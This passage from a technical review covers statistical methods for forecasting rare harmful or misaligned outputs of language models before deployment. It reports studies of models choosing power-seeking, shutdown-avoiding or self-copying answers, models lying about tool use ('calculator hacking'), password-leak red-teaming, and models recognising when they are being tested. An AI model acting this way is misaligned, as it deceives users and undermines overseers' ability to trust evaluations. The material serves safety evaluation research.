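The slope $a$ is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distribution. One, the Gumbel, has $S(\psi) = 1-e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}}$, where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set its position and width. For large $\psi$ this is close to $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$, whose logarithm is a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$. The reason to expect a Gumbel is an analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

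The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

1. She estimates the elicitation probability of each of her $m$ test prompts and converts it to a score.
2. She takes the ten highest scores and treats the $i$-th highest as the score that a share $i/(m+1)$ of prompts exceed.
3. She fits a straight line to the logarithms of these shares by least squares, which gives $a$ and $b$.
4. She extends the line to the score $Q(n)$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds.

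At that score, $S$ equals $1/n$, so $-\ln n = aQ(n) + b$, and therefore

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The version printed in the paper has $\ln n - b$, which appears to be a sign slip.

Suppose the fitted slope is −4 and the worst of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1.1%. Substituting that prompt's score into the line gives $b \approx -12.93$. With the printed sign, the same line would forecast an elicitation probability of 99% for that prompt. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the forecast score by $\ln 10/4 \approx 0.58$, which multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.56.

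| Prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.51 | 1.1% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 2.54 | 8% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 1.43 | 24% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 45% | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the line describes all the prompts, in which case the average elicitation probability is about 0.006%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one output each would show no failures about 94% of the time, but a test of 100,000 prompts would almost certainly produce at least one. The line also gives a behaviour frequency of about one in 1.8 million, counting prompts that would fail more than half the time.

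### Tests on dangerous instructions

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They estimated the risk from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, forecast it for larger sets, and compared the forecast with the measured value. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores, while their own method fits a line to the highest ten. Most of the tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024.

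The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | What counted as the behaviour | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | One exact sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | A keyword at a fixed point in that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | One exact sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

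The straight line did better each time, and its errors were more often on the cautious side. It underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other forecasts missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The error fell from about 2 powers of ten with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

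The exact-sentence measure takes little compute because a single pass through the model gives the probability. In a more realistic test that took more compute, the researchers sampled at least 100 outputs for each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 powers of ten. (The error in the probability itself is 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix.) When every test prompt was below 50% but a later prompt exceeded 50%, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time.

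When probabilities are estimated from 100 outputs each, the ten highest estimates are likely to be too high by chance. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%. The highest estimate would probably be 5% or 6%, and a line through the top ten would forecast further growth that doesn't exist. Sampling new outputs for those ten prompts would reveal the error.

### Misaligned choices and red-teaming

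The same approach can forecast which system prompts (the instructions developers use to give a model its role) will lead to misaligned behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For example, a government agency might ask the model to choose between analysing the agency's existing policies and writing new ones, where writing new ones counted as power-seeking. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer.

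The average error in the highest probability was 0.05 for the straight line and 0.12 for the log-normal method. However, a developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. In those cases the error was 0.14 for the straight line and 0.18 for the log-normal method, so the straight line's advantage fell from 0.07 to 0.04. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the log-normal method had a slightly lower error than the straight line (0.06 compared with 0.07). Answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what a model does when it can take actions.

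They also used the forecasts to choose between spending a red-teaming budget on a few attack prompts from a more expensive model or ten to a hundred times as many from a cheaper one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was usually better. The method is most useful for large differences, since the forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100.

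### Where the straight line can go wrong

Ten points determine a slope only loosely. Even the most efficient estimate of $1/a$ from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. If the true slope is −4, fitted slopes of −3 and −6 are therefore each one standard error away. Starting from 1.1% among 1,000 prompts, these two slopes give forecasts of 38% and 12% for 100,000 prompts. The worst prompt also varies by chance from one set of prompts to another. Even if the line were known exactly and the forecast for 100,000 prompts were 24%, the worst prompt's probability would be between 14% and 57% in 95% of such sets.

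*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the noise tends to push forecasts up. The method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, but the true rate, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to one in 1,800. For the tenth-highest score, the discrepancy is only about 5%. The line therefore overstates how fast risk grows as prompts are added. This is consistent with the red-teaming tests, where forecasts were too high on average, and more so for larger sets.

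The tail may also be curved. The Gumbel family covers the maxima of many distributions, including the normal, but the logarithm of a normal distribution's tail probability bends downwards. If the scores were normal and the line between the top 1% and the top 0.1% had a slope of −4, the worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts would be about 16% instead of the forecast 24%. If the tail bends upwards, the forecast is too low.

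A rare kind of prompt can cause a much larger error. Suppose one user prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time, and the rest follow the line in the example. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none that use the trick. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 24%. But 100,000 prompts in deployment would include about five that use the trick, with a 99.3% chance of at least one, so the worst-query risk would almost certainly be at least 90%. Fitting a better curve to the same test scores wouldn't help, because the scores would be the same if the trick didn't exist. The evaluator would need to test about 60,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including one that uses it.

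The risk grows as a forecast extends further beyond the test. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, but suggest that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. However, going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude. Any kind of prompt with a frequency between one in a thousand and one in a billion could be missing from the test but appear many times in deployment.

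Their method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as users' prompts. They suggest taking test prompts from past use or a trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. Forecasting during deployment would help because the developer could keep refitting the line to recent prompts.

### A test on real toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, using those marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the worst case was too low. In one example, a set of 250 prompts gave a forecast for 2,050 that was too low by a factor of about 60. (They chose this example to illustrate a large error.)

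This is the most important evidence against the method, because the prompts came from real users and the deployment set in the example was only about eight times larger than the test set. But all eleven models answered prompts from one collection, so their results are not independent. The first word of a reply is also a crude measure of harm. Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the tests on chemical and biological substances, because that would have required releasing potentially dangerous material. Neither paper covers the leading models of 2026.

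The forecast was less accurate when the test prompts came from a different source than the deployment prompts. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. An early version without a safeguard made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. They then blocked the parts of each update that would raise a prompt's risk. With this safeguard, the squared error in the password game fell by a factor of about 60, and the model became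 much less likely to leak the password. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

Training a model on a risk score can make the score misleading, because the model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, in text the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer outputs from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its outputs, and the trained model in none. They would still need to repeat such checks for other behaviours and for models with more than 8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained.

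### Forecasts without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from their importance sampling estimates, which cover harmful outputs in any wording. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

if the new prompts are independent draws from the same source. For example, if 2% of test prompts have an elicitation probability above 10%, the chance that 100 new prompts include at least one like that is 87%.

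They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and the forecasts closely matched the deployment results. These conditions made forecasting easy, however. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. If they split the paraphrases individually, as their description suggests, nearly every request also had some of its 25 paraphrases in the test set, so the deployment prompts were mostly new wordings of requests already tested.

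The formula also can't forecast an elicitation probability higher than the highest in the test. If the highest is 1.1%, $F(\tau)$ is 1 for any threshold above that, so the forecast chance that any new prompt exceeds the threshold is zero, however many new prompts there are. The straight line can forecast higher probabilities, but only by assuming a shape for the tail.

A third approach searches for worse prompts without assuming that shape. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) convert random numbers into strings of tokens and prompt a model with them. They estimate how likely extreme behaviour is by repeatedly keeping the most extreme cases and varying them, as Parulekar and Liu did with artificial activations.

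Eshra and colleagues measured the probability of excessively long replies in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and of endless repetition in the ten open ones. These probabilities varied substantially with both the model and the source of the prompts. The researchers therefore warn against treating them as rates in deployment, since some of the prompts were strings of tokens made from random numbers, which real users don't send.

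### How long until the first unsafe output

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (June 2025) uses a prompt's text to predict a lower bound on the number of outputs needed to get the first unsafe one. The bound is meant to hold for 90% of future prompts. If a prompt's elicitation probability were known to be 0.1% and its outputs were independent, the highest bound with a 90% chance of holding would be 106, because $0.999^{105}$ is about 90%. The average wait would be 1,000 outputs.

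In practice the evaluator doesn't know the elicitation probability, so she trains a predictor on prompts she has sampled many times. She then checks its bounds on a separate set of prompts. Many of these will produce no unsafe output before her sampling budget runs out, much as some patients are still alive when a medical trial ends, so the method uses statistics developed for such trials. It selects some of the prompts at random and draws enough outputs from each to check its bound. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four prompts. Prompts with high bounds need more outputs to check, so they get a lower chance of selection and a larger weight. The method then raises or lowers the bounds until the estimated share of bounds that fail is at most 10%.

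The researchers tested this on 99,442 unfinished sentences, using about 30 million completions from Llama 3.2 1B and an automatic toxicity classifier. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget tested. A simpler way of choosing how many outputs to draw gave unreliable bounds at small budgets. The guarantee requires the prompts to be independent draws from one source, but outputs for the same prompt need not be independent.

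The guarantee also holds only on average across prompts. If the bounds always held for ordinary prompts and never for the 5% that were attacks, they would hold for 95% of prompts and meet the 90% target. An evaluator therefore can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. The experiment also didn't test bounds for very rare failures. A prompt that fails once in a million outputs could have a bound of about 105,000 outputs, but the researchers capped the calibrated bounds below 2,400.

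## Searching real conversations for rare failures

A forecast from a small test depends on test prompts that resemble what users will send. A developer that already runs a popular chatbot has millions of such prompts in its recent conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes *deployment simulation*, in which OpenAI replays some of its recent chatbot conversations using a model it hasn't released yet.

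### Replaying recent conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
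4. Grader models label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour and any new ones from the audit. The share of replies they flag is the forecast, and the developer fixes the graders' instructions at this point.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of what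 OpenAI's models do.

The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates, but revised them after the model's release, once they had improved the simulation. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Which way the rates moved

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer first wants to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

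Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models failed on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three comparisons, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation still does better, but its lead is smaller than in the headline figures.

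The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 category-model pairs, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Much of that correlation comes from the large differences between categories. Fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremist content, so any forecast that gets the order roughly right will correlate well. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published real rates, while simply reusing GPT-5.2's real rates gives about 0.87.

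### Last period's rates and calculator hacking

The most important comparison is therefore with reusing the previous model's rates, and Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this baseline. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases that later occurred. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, and the test did not support the hypothesis ($p = 0.66$).

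The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
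| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common, which no amount of data from GPT-5.2 could have shown. The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight of the eleven categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is expected, because the simulation has errors of its own and the old rate is already close to the new one when little has changed. But the developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

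*Calculator hacking* produced the largest error. A model doing this uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, whereas using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given a figure only about three times too low. Chance can't explain the error. Even if the forecast came from just three cases in 200,000 replies, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would end at 4.4 per 100,000, far below the observed rate of 35.2.

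To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. For the categories with the worst forecasts, the rates differed from those of the original replies, which they wouldn't have if the simulation were faithful. The researchers suspect the main reason was software that differed from the version serving real users, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but a new forecast would have to confirm it.

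Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on the outside world. A coding agent may read and change hundreds of files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model generate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

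### How rare a new failure can be

Williams and colleagues audited the roughly 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The audit could have missed rare kinds, so they calculated how common a new kind would have to be for them to have almost certainly found it.

They assumed that the audit notices any new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, they allowed each kind a chance of 0.5%. The threshold is then the lowest rate $\theta$ for which

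$$P(\text{fewer than 10 cases in } 700{,}000) \le 0.005$$

This holds when the expected number of cases is about 20, because a count that averages 20 falls below ten only once in 200 samples. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a rate of about 0.003%. If a single case were enough for detection, the rule of three would give 0.0004%.

The threshold rises quickly if the audit is less sensitive than the researchers assumed. If it needed 50 cases to detect a pattern, the expected number of cases would have to be about 70, and the threshold would be 0.01%. A simulation of 200,000 replies has the same threshold even if the audit needs only ten cases.

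The evidence that the audit works comes from one case. The researchers ran it on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, and they conclude that the audit would have caught this behaviour before release. They call this evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common and they already knew about it.

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation, at the size it used, to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting, as in importance sampling. That wouldn't help if the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because users of the old model would have had no reason to ask for it.

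### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Replayed conversations should cause less of it than invented scenarios because real people wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests. Some real conversations look like tests because people try out what the model can do or paste in their homework. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, and the rate in simulated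 ones was within a factor of 2.6 of that. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, they appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of outputs.

This is strong evidence that conventional tests are easy to spot, but weaker evidence that a new model can't spot a simulation. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new one might notice that they don't sound like its own. Searching the reasoning also misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

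The problem has become more pressing with newer models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests and acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Transformer, an AI news site, the testing organisation Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were little evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

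### The same method on public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, the public collection on which Schwarzer and Niekum found the straight-line forecast too low. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then compared how often these replies were flagged with how often replies were flagged in real use.

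Although the conversations were two to three years old and about two-thirds had at most two user messages, the forecasts were still informative. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65 across categories spanning four orders of magnitude, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. In Williams and colleagues' comparison on three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

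The errors were far larger, by a factor of about 37, for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Few WildChat conversations involve tools or long tasks. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for those categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and accuracy fell most in judging whether a model concealed its uncertainty.

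Sheahan and Carroll write that 100,000 replies let them estimate rates as low as 0.001%. But at that rate they would expect only one case, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. They note that the rate must be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults such as overconfidence may drive both rankings, so the agreement does not necessarily mean that ordinary chats reveal the risk of serious misconduct. They also warn that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

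### When false alarms outnumber the failures

These are all rates of flagged replies, and when failures are rare, even a very good grader can flag mostly harmless ones. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies it passes. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is a real failure, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

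| In a million outputs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless outputs | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Less than 1% of the alarms are real, and the flagged rate is about 100 times the true one. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since it could add only one more true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the specificity would have to be about 99.9991%. To establish that by the rule of three, an evaluator would need to test the grader on over 300,000 outputs known to be harmless, and the grader would have to flag none of them.

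OpenAI's graders must have a lower false-positive rate than the one in the example, at least in some categories. They flagged extremist content in only 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so their false-positive rate for that category can't be much higher than that. But the published rates don't show how many of those flags were correct. Checking the forecast after release doesn't show this either, because the same grader labels both the replies used for the forecast and the replies after release. If all its flags were wrong but equally common in both sets, the forecast would still match the measured rate.

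### Correcting for grader error

If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, she can in principle remove their effect. Let $r$ be the true failure rate, $f$ the flagged rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The flagged outputs are the failures that the grader catches plus the harmless outputs that it gets wrong:

$$f = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r)$$

Solving for $r$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does in its derivation, gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which dates from 1978:

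$$\hat r = \frac{f+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

The correction formula works well for common behaviour. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and flags 42% of outputs. The corrected rate is $(0.42-0.30)/0.60$, or 20%. In the rare example, the grader flags 0.1009% of outputs, and the formula gives the correct rate of one in 100,000.

But in the rare example, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the specificity is enough to ruin the estimate. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 99.9% when it is really 99.89%, her corrected rate is about 12 in 100,000, twelve times the true rate. If it is really 99.91%, the corrected rate is negative.

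Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes the uncertainty about the grader. The evaluator measures specificity on $m_0$ outputs that people have labelled harmless and sensitivity on $m_1$ that they have labelled as failures. With $n$ outputs in the main test, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-r)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0}+r^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

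For rare failures, the first two terms account for nearly all of the error, and the third is negligible. With a million outputs, the first term alone gives a standard error of 3.5 in 100,000, even if she knows the specificity exactly. This is because the number of false alarms varies by about 32 from sample to sample, while there are only nine true alarms. If she measured specificity on 10,000 harmless outputs, the second term raises the standard error to about 35 in 100,000. Reducing that term to half the true rate would take about 50 million labelled outputs.

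A better remedy is to read everything the grader flags. Someone who reads all 1,009 flagged outputs and labels them correctly will find the nine real failures. Dividing nine by the grader's sensitivity gives an estimate of ten failures in the million outputs, or one in 100,000. The standard error is about a third of that rate, making the estimate roughly ten times more precise than the formula's. This method still requires knowing the sensitivity, and people who search long lists for rare targets tend to miss some. A second grader model could leave fewer outputs to read. If the two made errors independently, both would wrongly flag only about one harmless output in the million, but graders often misclassify the same ambiguous text.

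The correction can also fail when failures are common. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens as the denominator $s+c-1$, known as Youden's $J$, gets small. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1 and a grader that guesses has a $J$ of 0. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the other quantities. (A high $J$ is no guarantee for rare failures, since the grader in the example has a $J$ of 0.899.)

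Comparing two models is riskier still if the evaluator measures the grader's error rates once and uses them for both. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, and a comparison with shared error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler's simulations show that when $J$ differs enough between models, the corrected comparison is worse than the raw one, so he recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

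A small shift of this kind could also mislead a developer that replays conversations. If a new model's style lowered a grader's specificity from 99.99% to 99.98%, the flagged rate would rise by ten in 100,000. That increase is larger than the entire flagged rate for extremism, self-harm or mental health in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the developer would think the model had become much worse.

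### Failures that nobody has named

A grader can only count what someone has told it to look for. To estimate how much remains undiscovered, an evaluator can use the same method biologists use to decide how many more genomes to sequence. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

Suppose she reads 2,000 random outputs and sorts the failures into kinds. Some kinds appear many times, and six appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next output shows a new kind is

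$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{6}{2{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, imagine shuffling the 2,000 outputs. If one of the six singletons had come last, it would have been new to her, and no other output would have been. The last output was therefore equally likely to be any of the 2,000, of which six would have been a surprise.

In symbols, a kind with probability $p_i$ appears exactly once in $n$ outputs with probability $n p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

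$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

which is exactly the average chance of a new kind after $n-1$ outputs. The evaluator has read $n$, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes.

The estimate is rough because it is based on a count of only six. Treating that as an ordinary random count gives a range from about 0.1% to 0.65%. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much looser. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes one under which, after 2,000 outputs, there is at most a 5% probability that the chance of a new kind is more than 3.9 percentage points above its average.

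The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds are missing or how serious they are. A total of 0.3% could consist of 30 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 outputs or 3,000 kinds that each occur once in a million, and any of them could be trivial or catastrophic. Undiscovered kinds can remain even when the estimate is zero. If a single undiscovered kind occurs once in 10,000 outputs, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 2,000 outputs contains no case of it and so it adds nothing to the count.

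The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. If she groups her six singletons into three cases of bad legal advice and three of bad medical advice, no kind has appeared exactly once and the estimate falls from 0.3% to zero. She should set her sorting rules before she counts.

### Reading until nothing new appears

People who build products with language models often use a simpler rule. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise developers to read at least 100 traces (complete records of user sessions) and continue until they stop finding new kinds of failure. They suggest making notes on the first 30 without help from an AI agent, whose guesses could bias the reader. Researchers who analyse interviews also stop when they no longer find anything new, and call this point *saturation*.

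The rule is good at finding common problems. A failure that affects 5% of sessions will almost certainly appear in a sample of 100, but one that affects 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing. A run of sessions with no new kinds of failure is weaker evidence than it seems that few kinds remain. If a product has 50 kinds of failure, each affecting one session in 1,000, the reader will probably have seen about five of them after 100 sessions. There is then a 40% chance that the next 20 sessions show nothing new, and she might well stop with about 45 kinds undiscovered.

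She would have had a warning if she had used the Good-Turing estimate. Nearly all of the five kinds would have appeared exactly once, so she would have estimated a chance of about 4% to 5% that the next session would show a new one. She would only have needed to tally the sessions she had already read. The estimate requires a random sample, but Husain and Shankar recommend choosing varied sessions. That helps reviewers find more kinds of failure, but the estimate then no longer describes what users will encounter.

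For each failure that needs a model as grader, they recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples, with 30 to 50 good outputs in the final test where possible. Even if the grader passes all 50 good outputs, it could still wrongly flag up to 6% of good outputs, by the rule of three. That error rate is tolerable for a failure that affects a fifth of sessions, but if the failure affects only one in 1,000, most alarms could be false.

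### User reactions as a clue

Reading conversations at random is a slow way to find rare failures, so it helps to know where to look. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI applied to ChatGPT conversations and published in January. It uses models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, check whether the chatbot caused the change, and group the problems by theme. Researchers don't have to specify in advance what kind of failure to look for.

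In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the chatbot wrote code that deleted entire rows. A grader reading only that reply might have found nothing wrong. The failure became clear when the user replied, annoyed, that all the data was gone. Deployment simulation would have missed this evidence because it ends with the new model's reply, before any user responds.

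Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Searching only those conversations saves a modest amount of effort. If violations occur in 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations and 2 in 10,000 of those where the mood worsened, a reader needs about 15,000 of the latter instead of 30,000 ordinary ones for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. Most of the benefit comes from what the reader can learn about the failure from the user's reaction.

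The method misses failures that please the user. Someone who gets working instructions for a weapon has no reason to be upset, and neither does someone who believes a flattering lie. Sheahan reports that the models sometimes flagged problems that users apparently hadn't noticed, but these were in conversations that had gone badly for some reason. The method also needs real users, so it finds a failure only after users have encountered it.

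Sheahan tested the grader models on a set of conversations with known problems, and newer models did better at finding them without raising false alarms. But problems were much more common in this set than in real traffic. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 99% of alarms are real when half the conversations are bad, but only about 8% are real when one in 1,000 is bad.

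## How people judge a distribution from a sample

However good the graders are, a person eventually reads a set of outputs and forms an impression of how the model behaves. Psychologists have studied such impressions for half a century, mostly using numbers, coin flips, gambles and simple pictures, which are easy to take in and have clear values. Someone reading a model's answers must first interpret each one, so she may well do worse than the participants in these experiments.

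### Expecting small samples to match their source

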